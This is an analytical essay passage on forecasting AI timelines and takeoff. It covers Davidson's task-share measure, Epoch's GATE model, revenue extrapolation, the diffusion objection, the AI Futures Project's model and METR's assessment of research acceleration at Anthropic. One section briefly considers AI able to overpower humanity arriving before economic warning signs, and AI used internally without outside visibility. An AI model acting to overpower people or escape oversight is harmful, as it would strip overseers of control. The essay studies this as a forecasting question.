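Davidson's own forecasts support the commenter's concern that a year was too long for a test of "readily". In the companion post, he gave about a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and about a 10% chance that it would last less than three months. In those cases, a company that began adapting to AI when it reached 20% would still be adapting when it reached 100%, so nobody could confirm the start of takeoff by watching companies put the AI to work.

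The test can still measure a takeoff of three months, because an AI counts from the day it exists, as long as companies could adapt to it within a year. The year determines which tasks count and isn't added to any date. Companies usually have to reorganise a job before AI can do part of it, since one person with the full context normally does all of its connected tasks. Reorganising often takes longer than a year, so an AI may be good at a fifth of the tasks in many jobs and still fail the test.

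Davidson recognises that this narrows the gap between 20% and 100%. A shorter limit would exclude still more partial uses of AI. If the limit were a month, the first AI to reach 20% would have to fit into companies almost as they are now, and an AI that good might be close to reaching 100%. Forecasters who expect milestones only months apart would be right to want a shorter limit, but changing the limit would probably also shorten the takeoff they measure.

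### The same idea in GATE

Epoch AI built a similar measure into an economic model, described in *GATE* (2025). The model ranks all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest. AI can do harder tasks as more effective compute goes into the largest training run, and developers can extend its range somewhat by using more computing power each time they run it. Automation then increases output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power and research. Epoch AI calls this feedback loop the model's core dynamic.

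*GATE* defines the start of automation less precisely than Davidson does. Epoch AI says users can interpret it as the point where AI does 10% or 20% of tasks. The model also doesn't distinguish between cognitive and physical tasks, so full automation in *GATE* includes physical work such as fixing pipes. Taken literally, that is closer to the survey question on full automation of labour than to Davidson's AGI.

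*GATE* separates the share of tasks AI can do from AI's effect on the economy. It treats tasks as complements, so doing much more of one is of limited use without more of the others. It also allows two extreme assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over, either that they move to the remaining tasks immediately or that they never work again.

The table below uses *GATE*'s formula for combining tasks to show how many times larger the economy's total labour input would become if AI did its tasks in unlimited amounts. The strength of the complementarity between tasks (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) is illustrative.

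| Share of tasks automated | If displaced workers never work again | If they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Total output would grow by less, because production also needs equipment, land and natural resources. Even so, the same AI has very different effects depending on what work people move to next, and most of the effect comes from automating the last few tasks. Two forecasters could therefore agree on when AI will be able to do 90% of tasks but disagree by years about when it will be transformative.

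*GATE* assumes a fixed set of tasks but acknowledges that new ones could appear as automation proceeds. Davidson's measure has the same limitation. If people take up new kinds of work after 2020, AI could reach 100% of the 2020 list while people still have plenty to do.

### When AI revenue rivals world output

Revenue is much easier to observe than a share of tasks. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project described a simple forecast that extends the growth of AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. Revenue at the leading companies was then roughly $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. Reaching $100 trillion would require a 5,000-fold increase. At that growth rate, revenue would increase about 4,750-fold in six years, so it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

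On this trend, revenue should have been about $73 billion by the end of November 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue alone was about $50 billion by then, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), so the industry was probably close to the trend. But OpenAI's figure had barely changed in two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at almost three times the previous year's, well short of 4.1-fold growth.

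Kokotajlo had said in advance that he would take revenue growth of fourfold or more across AI in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for longer ones. OpenAI's growth falls between the two. If the industry's total revenue tripled every year from the end of 2025, it would reach $100 trillion in the autumn of 2033. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in the spring of 2038.

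The choice of threshold matters less if growth stays fast. At 4.1-fold annual growth, revenue would reach $10 trillion, Davidson's value for the start of takeoff, in the spring of 2030 and $100 trillion about 20 months later. If revenue doubled each year instead, the two thresholds would be more than three years apart.

The larger problem is that no amount of revenue clearly corresponds to human-level AI, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Revenue is what customers pay for AI's work, which may be far less than the work is worth to them. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition could push the price down towards the cost of running it. AI might then do most of the world's cognitive work for a small fraction of what people used to earn for it. Davidson expects automated tasks to make up a shrinking share of world output, as people spend more of their money on whatever remains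 scarce.

Large AI revenue can also arrive before human-level AI or lag behind it. Companies could earn trillions of dollars from AI that does a few valuable tasks well and needs people for the rest. Or a developer could keep its most capable AI for its own research, in which case human-level AI would exist without earning anything from customers.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used revenue as one of three ways to estimate how much effective compute the automated coder will require. The other two use the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and how much AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters prefer the speedup method, but each weighted the three methods to produce an overall forecast.

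All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. It is a good sign that the dates don't depend on a single trend. But nobody has seen an automated coder, so each method requires a guess about what level of revenue, task length or speed-up would accompany one. The methods may agree partly because people with similar expectations made the guesses.

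### The diffusion objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think AGI is the wrong thing to forecast. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), they contrast it with the atomic bomb. Once a bomb exploded, nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb affected the world immediately. They don't expect AGI to be as easy to recognize or to have such immediate effects. In their view, no particular level of ability stands out as the one that matters, and a company's announcement that it had reached AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

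Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on diffusion, the process by which a technology spreads into ordinary use. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the products people build with it, their early adoption and the later changes in how people work. A large language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product, but most of the economic benefit comes later, as companies train staff and reorganise and governments change laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity, computers and the internet. They point out that even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the transformation came from sustaining it for decades.

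Electrification is the best-documented case. American factories waited two to four decades for their productivity gains, mostly because owners were slow to redesign them rather than because motors needed to improve. Many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the rest of the factory, including the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They had little reason to do this until their old buildings and equipment wore out.

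Narayanan and Kapoor also object to defining AGI by its effects. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which they describe as a property of the world rather than of an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. If society doesn't, no improvement in the AI will meet the definition. And as AI makes some work cheap, people will move to other work that is still valuable, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" will keep changing.

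This criticism applies fully to Karnofsky's first definition, which nobody can apply until a revolution has happened. It is weaker against Davidson's measure, which fixes the tasks at their 2020 values and counts what AI could do if organisations adapted. It still applies in part, because whether organisations can profitably adapt within a year depends on laws, customers and rival technologies. The share of tasks AI can readily do might therefore change even if nobody improved the AI.

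### Three replies

One reply is that software spreads faster than motors. Sarma and colleagues cite ChatGPT's rapid growth and cloud computing, which show that a new model can reach users almost at once. This removes the delay in delivering the technology but does little to shorten the delays in reorganising work, which were the main obstacle when factories adopted electric motors and are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

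A better reply is that sufficiently capable AI may need less reorganisation. Factories had to be rebuilt because a motor could replace only part of the existing setup. Davidson argues similarly in the companion post that AI can usually do 20% of a job only after years of restructuring, but an AI that can do the whole job could take it over as it stands. Such an AI might also help with its own adoption, for instance by giving regulators honest and convincing reasons to let it cure more diseases.

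Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that AI will be a "drop-in replacement" for workers. They argue that companies will still need to evaluate AI carefully and fit it into their procedures, and that each field will need separate work to make it useful. Whether they are right depends on how closely future AI resembles a new employee. The history of motors and computers is a good guide until AI can learn a job from its colleagues. After that it may be a poor one, because employers routinely hire people without redesigning the company around them.

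Davidson accepts much of their case. He expected AI's abilities to go from 20% to 100% in about three years, but he thought that, if AI did what its developers intended, it would take around ten years for people to use it for more than 95% of economic tasks. He expected ordinary delays, resistance from workers and organisations that stood to lose, and caution about letting AI make important decisions. But he also thought the effect could be sudden, because AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research until those systems were superhuman, and then try to deploy them everywhere.

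The third reply is that some of the most important effects don't require diffusion. AI companies can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers, and they face fewer regulations there. Davidson therefore expected AI to affect AI research almost as soon as it was able to. He gave about a 15% chance that AI able to overpower humanity would exist before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the rest of the economy, which corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks. In that case, someone watching economic statistics would get very little warning.

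Narayanan and Kapoor respond that this confuses capability with power. People decide what an AI may do, and companies have commercial reasons not to let it act without oversight. Their argument is a reason to doubt the 15%, but the warning would still be missing, because outsiders can't easily see how much freedom a company gives an AI that only its staff use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, since computing power, data and researchers' habits would hold it back. But they grant that they could be wrong, and they want early warning systems for AI that improves itself. METR estimates that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in late 2026, which is far from an unlimited speed-up but is the kind of change such a system should detect. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improving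 AI, so a date for AGI gives poor warning of it. A date for SAR would give better warning, because SAR describes what happens inside the developer.

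## How reference points enter timeline and takeoff models

Forecasting SAR requires more than extending a trend, because AI that helps with research also changes how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model simulates this feedback. It estimates when an imaginary leading AI company will reach each of the group's milestones. AC and SAR mark the points where the company's progress begins to depend on a new factor, while TED-AI and ASI are only labels for later points in the simulation.

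### From coding to superintelligence

The model measures AI's ability in effective compute, which a company can increase by training on more chips or by finding better algorithms. The simulation goes through four steps:

1. The forecaster sets the amount of effective compute that AC will need. The first version of the model based this on METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that an AI completes at a given success rate. Since August 2026 the forecaster can base it on coding uplift instead, meaning how much AI speeds up the company's software engineers.
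2. The company's chips and staff grow along projected paths while AI takes over more of the coding. Researchers can then carry out experiments faster, so they find better algorithms sooner and effective compute grows faster. This continues until the company has AC.
3. Once AI does all the coding, better coding helps less and less, because the company has a limited number of chips for experiments. Progress now speeds up mainly because AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The company has SAR when AI's taste matches that of its top researchers.
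4. AI then improves itself without human researchers. In some simulations it becomes superintelligent within months. In others progress fizzles out and the company needs many more chips to get there.

The forecasters run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of results gives them a probability distribution. They admit that data support only some of the values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

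The time from AC to SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. Forecasters disagree most visibly about the last factor. Lifland and colleagues report that in August, Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast taste improves with effective compute was 30% higher than Lifland's, even after Lifland had raised his in response to early results from P-Zero Research.

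### From research ability to general ability

The model tracks only AI's coding ability and research taste, not how well it can practise law, diagnose patients or design engines. TED-AI must match top experts at virtually all such tasks, so to predict when it will arrive, the forecasters guess how far AI's research taste must rise beyond the SAR level before AI would also be that good at everything else. They measure this distance in multiples of the gap between a median researcher and a top one.

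The AI Futures Project calls this translation "very rough", and it is the weakest part of the model because nobody has observed how superhuman research taste relates to skill at law, whereas there is at least some data on how quickly AI is getting better at coding. The model's date for TED-AI will be too early if AI that is superb at research still has poor vision. It will be too late if companies train AI directly on ordinary office jobs and those turn out to be easier than research.

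When the group gives dates for "AGI", it means TED-AI, so its best-known date depends on the step it trusts least. Its dates for AC and SAR don't depend on that step.

### How much the threshold matters

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AC would require a three-year time horizon at an 80% success rate. The AI Futures Project reported that by the spring he had cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He was never confident about either figure, and in December he had asked whether a one-month horizon might be enough or whether AC would need 100 years.

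Suppose the horizon doubles at a constant rate of once every four months, which was Kokotajlo's estimate in the spring. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so cutting the required horizon from three years to one brings AC forward by about six months. Going from one month to 100 years is a 1,200-fold increase, or 10.2 doublings, so raising the requirement by that much delays AC by nearly three and a half years.

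The delay is shorter if the doublings get faster. The table below starts from the day AI reaches a one-month horizon, with an initial doubling time of four months. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon AC requires | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 months | 13 months |
| 3 years | 21 months | 17 months |
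| 100 years | 41 months | 26 months |
| Every length of task | Never | 40 months |

The bottom row shows why the AI Futures Project doesn't use a plain exponential trend. On the natural interpretation, an AI has a horizon of one month if an employer should use it for coding tasks much shorter than a month but hire a person for tasks much longer than that. With a constant doubling time, the horizon eventually passes 100 years but always stays finite, so there are always longer tasks for which the employer should hire a person. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so anyone who expects such an AI to exist one day must expect the trend to depart from an exponential.

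Shrinking doublings make this possible because infinitely many of them can fit into a finite time. In the table's example, they take a total of 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Kokotajlo accepts that the change might come as a sudden jump instead. But since nobody knows when the jump would happen, he thinks a forecaster's probability that it has happened should still rise fairly smoothly over time.

AC itself may not need an infinite horizon. Companies divide large programming projects among many people, so an AI that can handle a year's work might be able to replace all of them. Someone who believes this could use an exponential trend with a threshold of one year. Kokotajlo replies that an exponential requires a different interpretation of "horizon", which may in turn require a different threshold.

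The forecast for AC depends heavily on the choice of curve. With Kokotajlo's other December estimates unchanged, a plain exponential delayed AC by five years, to 2034, though a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030. In February 2026, METR criticised the model for this sensitivity, finding that changing one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. METR suspected that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this parameter precisely, and suggested that even rough estimates of uplift would give a much narrower range.

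### Replacing task length with uplift

The group had wanted uplift data for some time, and in August it adopted extrapolating uplift as its preferred method. Lifland and colleagues described a simple version, which assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means that AI isn't helping. Kokotajlo's median estimates for the three inputs were that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20.

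Uplift minus one therefore has to go from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. Using the full model's figure of 32 delays AC only until September 2028. Disagreement about the threshold changes the forecast date much less than it does with time horizon.

Disagreement about the current uplift matters more. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. The table shows how much this disagreement affects the forecast if Kokotajlo's doubling time stays the same.

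| Uplift in August 2026 | AC if it needs an uplift of 20 | AC if it needs an uplift of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Spring 2030 | August 2030 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 | January 2028 |

An advantage of this method is that researchers can run better studies of present uplift, whereas they can't study a system that doesn't exist yet. However, the doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because one of the models, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower.

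### Takeoff as a series of doublings

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from AC to ASI. It models takeoff using the time each doubling of research uplift takes. Research uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the company's software research as a whole. Each doubling takes *b* times as long as the last. If *b* is less than 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the company gets no more chips.

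The model behind *AI 2027* calculated *b* from a number called *r*, which describes how quickly the returns to research diminish. For uplift to double, the total amount of research done must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But AI is now doing that research twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

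*b* = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1, the work and the speed both double, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. The *AI 2027* model used an *r* of 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which give *b* values of 0.64 and 0.78.

The December 2025 model instead estimates *b* from the gap between top and median researchers, the speed at which AI's taste improves, and the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. The median result was about 1.2, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves, which it based on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. The result is very uncertain, with *b* below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 (about the level in the *AI 2027* model) in 17%.

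The following table shows what these values would mean if the first doubling took three months. That starting figure is invented.

| *b* | Time for uplift to grow 32-fold (5 doublings) | Time for uplift to grow 1,000-fold (10 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 7 months | 8 months |
| 0.78 | 10 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 22 months | 6.5 years |

The definition of ASI hardly affects the length of takeoff if *b* is well below 1, because AI goes from the lower level to the higher one in a few weeks or months. If *b* is 1.2, choosing the higher level adds more than four and a half years. Two forecasters who agree about everything except what counts as superintelligence might therefore forecast takeoffs of almost the same length or of very different lengths, depending on *b*, which neither can measure.

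A *b* of 1.2 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff in the full model, because the company keeps adding chips and its automated coders keep improving. With Lifland's December estimates, the model gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in less than a year and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware and the wider economy. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer chips.

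The group has since made the model's takeoff somewhat slower. Until August 2026, the simulated company could use a new algorithm in its best AI immediately, without retraining the AI. Halstead suspected that the model left out other delays too, and gave a 25% chance that some unknown obstacle would make the time from AC to TED-AI at least six months.

In the model, early AC and fast takeoff tend to occur together because they depend on some of the same quantities. Among simulations that reached the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a *b* lower than the one in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo doubts that the real world works this way, because if AC comes late, companies will have built up an enormous stock of chips by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

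### Why the dates moved

Kokotajlo's median for the start of the intelligence explosion was 2027 when he and his colleagues began writing *AI 2027* in summer 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by the time they published it in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, they kept the original dates because he still considered 2027 the most likely year and because changing them would have been annoying. Lifland gave a similar explanation in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), adding that nearly everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

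The two men's medians for automated coding have since moved in both directions:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 (AC) | Late 2029 | 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 (AC) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 (AC) | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and new data |

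The superhuman coder is a somewhat harder target than AC, so the first row understates how far the forecasts slipped during 2025.

Newspapers covered the December delay as news about AI. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that autonomous coding was now likely in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and it quoted Kokotajlo as writing that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. But most of the shift in the model came from changes to the model. With every parameter at its median, the old version gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five years roughly as follows:

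- Two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. The old model had assumed that doubling research speed would permanently double the growth of software efficiency, even as good ideas became harder to find. It also contained a bug that made AI too helpful too early.
- One year came from slower projected growth in the company's chips and staff.
- One year came from including the chips that researchers need for experiments, which the old model had ignored.
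- One year came from new parameter values. Time horizons at the 80% success rate had grown more slowly than expected, which accounted for 0.6 of this year.

Only about seven months of the five-year delay in the forecast clearly came from new data on AI progress. The projections of chips and staff may also reflect some evidence, but the rest came from correcting mistakes and omissions. Such corrections are good reasons to revise a forecast, but they don't mean that AI progress had slowed down.

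Davidson's takeoff model gave 2040 for AGI with his original settings. According to the AI Futures Project, updating only the data on computing power and algorithms, which both advanced faster than expected, moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The spring 2026 revision was based mostly on new evidence. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon test, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new version, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

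Kokotajlo's reduced horizon requirement is harder to classify. A new AI system had impressed him, which is evidence, but he revised his opinion of how good an AI has to be to count as AC. On a plain exponential with four-month doublings, the lower requirement accounts for about six months of a shift of roughly a year and a half. When forecasters revise their thresholds, someone who sees only the dates can't tell whether AI has progressed or the threshold has dropped.

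In August the group clarified the question its forecasters were answering. Until then, some had assumed that governments wouldn't slow AI down, while the group's documents implied that the dates allowed for such delays. The forecasters now forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This probably made some dates earlier without any change in beliefs about AI.

The group had also been comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the world seemed to be moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the measures used. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because of this comparison.

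### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed the company's data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. In November, they estimated that the pace had doubled for well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

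The public evidence comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up.

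Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Simple arithmetic on METR's figures gives about the same answer as the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds 0.72, for a speed-up of 1.72. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had given this result less than a 4% chance. By this measure, the world was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

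A speed-up of 1.7 or 2 in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers contribute only better algorithms, while the growth in training compute stays the same. If algorithms had been providing half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, or two and a half times as fast if they had been providing two-thirds. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the credit, she uses a range of two to three.

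Finding better algorithms takes labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't change, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times as much labour, because the rate grows with the square root of labour. This gives a range of four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is about ten, which she calls very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

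Kokotajlo's August inputs imply that AI would make software engineers about 2.5 times as fast by November. Cotra's figure is four times that, and it covers all research labour, which AI should speed up less than coding. If METR is right about the pace of progress, either AI was already much more useful in August than Kokotajlo thought, or the inference from progress back to labour is mistaken. Equal weights for labour and chips are a convenient assumption, and the answer depends heavily on them.

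### Turning the speed-up into a date

The November update focused on SAR and used several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulations from the existing model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
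| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth of staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, the most bullish forecaster, Kokotajlo, had given even odds of SAR before 2029. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. That range has to account for both the uncertainty about SAR and the "very rough" step from research to general ability.

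The earliest date in the table is the least reliable. To get it, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate and looked at when those reached SAR. Such a large speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the date rests on a small and unusual set of simulations. In the typical simulation that remained, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If the model went wrong for some other reason, these simulations match METR's estimate by accident and their dates mean little. Requiring the simulations also to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates.

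The methods give fairly similar results, but they aren't independent. They rely heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic and on figures from Anthropic or its staff, so a mistake in the company's data could affect several of them at once. Most of the simple extrapolations also assume that AI won't speed up research any further, so their dates will be too late if the acceleration continues.

Unlike the December delay, this revision came mainly from evidence. The forecasters changed their forecasts first and then looked for what was wrong with their model, and their preliminary search didn't reach a firm conclusion. The revision casts doubt on the largest single change in the December remodelling, which had lowered the estimate of AI's effect on research before full automation. Eleven months later, that effect turned out to be bigger than the new model predicted. Removing the old model's bugs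 was still right, but they may have been offsetting an error in the opposite direction. Lifland's habit of adding time for unknown mistakes, which had helped him in 2025, also made his August forecast worse.

### Evidence for a smaller acceleration

When METR included models from every developer, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts METR's conclusion but grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading.

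By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

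DeepMind's figures show why the share of code that AI writes shouldn't be treated as a measure of uplift. They don't refute METR's estimate, because one company may get much more out of AI than another. They may also have quickly become outdated. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, named AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains. An interview is weaker evidence than an index, but this one makes DeepMind hard to cite as a clear case of no acceleration.

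Even if AI is speeding up research now, the effect may not keep growing. In July 2026, Epoch AI argued that only so much research can happen in parallel. A company with a thousand automated researchers can test a thousand ideas at once, but an experiment that builds on an earlier result has to wait for it. The AI Futures Project's model already includes a penalty for doing coding work in parallel. With Kokotajlo's settings, 100 times as many coders help only about as much as making each coder 10 times as fast.

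This matters for Cotra's estimate because her tenfold uplift is a gain in speed. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and she doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same gain. If the coding penalty applied to all research, a company that only added more AI researchers would need 100 times as much labour for a tenfold gain and 400 times as much for a twentyfold one. Faster AI systems would avoid some of this penalty, but they would still wait for experiments to finish. Kokotajlo has said he wants to think more about such limits, since the model assumes that a shortage of chips for experiments will hold research back first.

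METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outside readers can't tell whether METR considered the limits on parallel research or how much weight it gave them.

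## Whether uneven abilities leave a single human level

The AI Futures Project's model tracks AI's coding ability and research taste and infers all its other abilities from them. If all of AI's abilities really rose together, AI would pass the human level once, and forecasters would only have to argue about the date. But AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and falls short at others, a pattern often called jaggedness. This leads to an objection to TED-AI and similar reference points:

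1. AI's abilities are uneven compared with people's, and will stay that way.
2. An AI meets a definition that covers virtually all tasks only when its weakest abilities reach the standard.
3. The first AI to qualify will therefore be far above the human level at most things.
4. By then, the events that the milestone was meant to mark will already have happened.

The first three claims are largely right, though the second depends on how many exceptions a definition allows. The fourth is true of only some events.

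### How uneven AI is in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, for less than $3 each on average. Raju (2026) writes in *TheoPhysEval* that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but that experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. One problem, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, involves constructing a quantum system with two adjustable parameters and working out how it behaves at one special point.

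Yet Raju also discusses why AI agents haven't led any breakthroughs in the field. A likely reason is that, as the physicist John Sous (2026) argues in *Is Physics Dead?*, the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation to do. When Robert Laughlin explained the fractional quantum Hall effect in 1983, no computer could directly calculate the behavior of so many interacting electrons. He instead guessed the form of the solution, which won him a Nobel Prize. Sous finds that during a research project, the best models still drift, forget what they have already established and often struggle to identify the next step.

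AI research shows a similar split. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

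These comparisons exaggerate how uneven any single AI is, because Astra is a later model than Sol. Even one model's scores on different tests aren't on the same scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws and 72.6% on a test of using a computer for everyday work. The last score may be lower because Astra is worse at that kind of work, or because the test is harder.

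Some apparent weaknesses come from faults in the tests. Sol scored only 32% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, and Astra did no better. But physicists at Yale who re-graded leading physics tests for Sous and his colleagues found that the tests were faulty and that the best models were already close to the top score.

Other weaknesses depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar environments whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning.

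A fair measure of unevenness has to put every ability on the same scale. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose counting how many standard deviations an AI is above or below the human average on each task. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those numbers, so an AI that is equally far ahead of people at everything scores zero. They illustrate it with two tests:

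| | Mathematics contest | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above | 1.02 below | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above | 0.47 above | 0.91 |

The newer model is less uneven because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics, though two tests are far too few to judge a model by. Morris and colleagues suggest capping each score, for example at 3 standard deviations above people, so that extreme scores don't dominate the index. But the cap may also lower the index when abilities remain uneven. An AI that was 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 30 at another would count as perfectly even.

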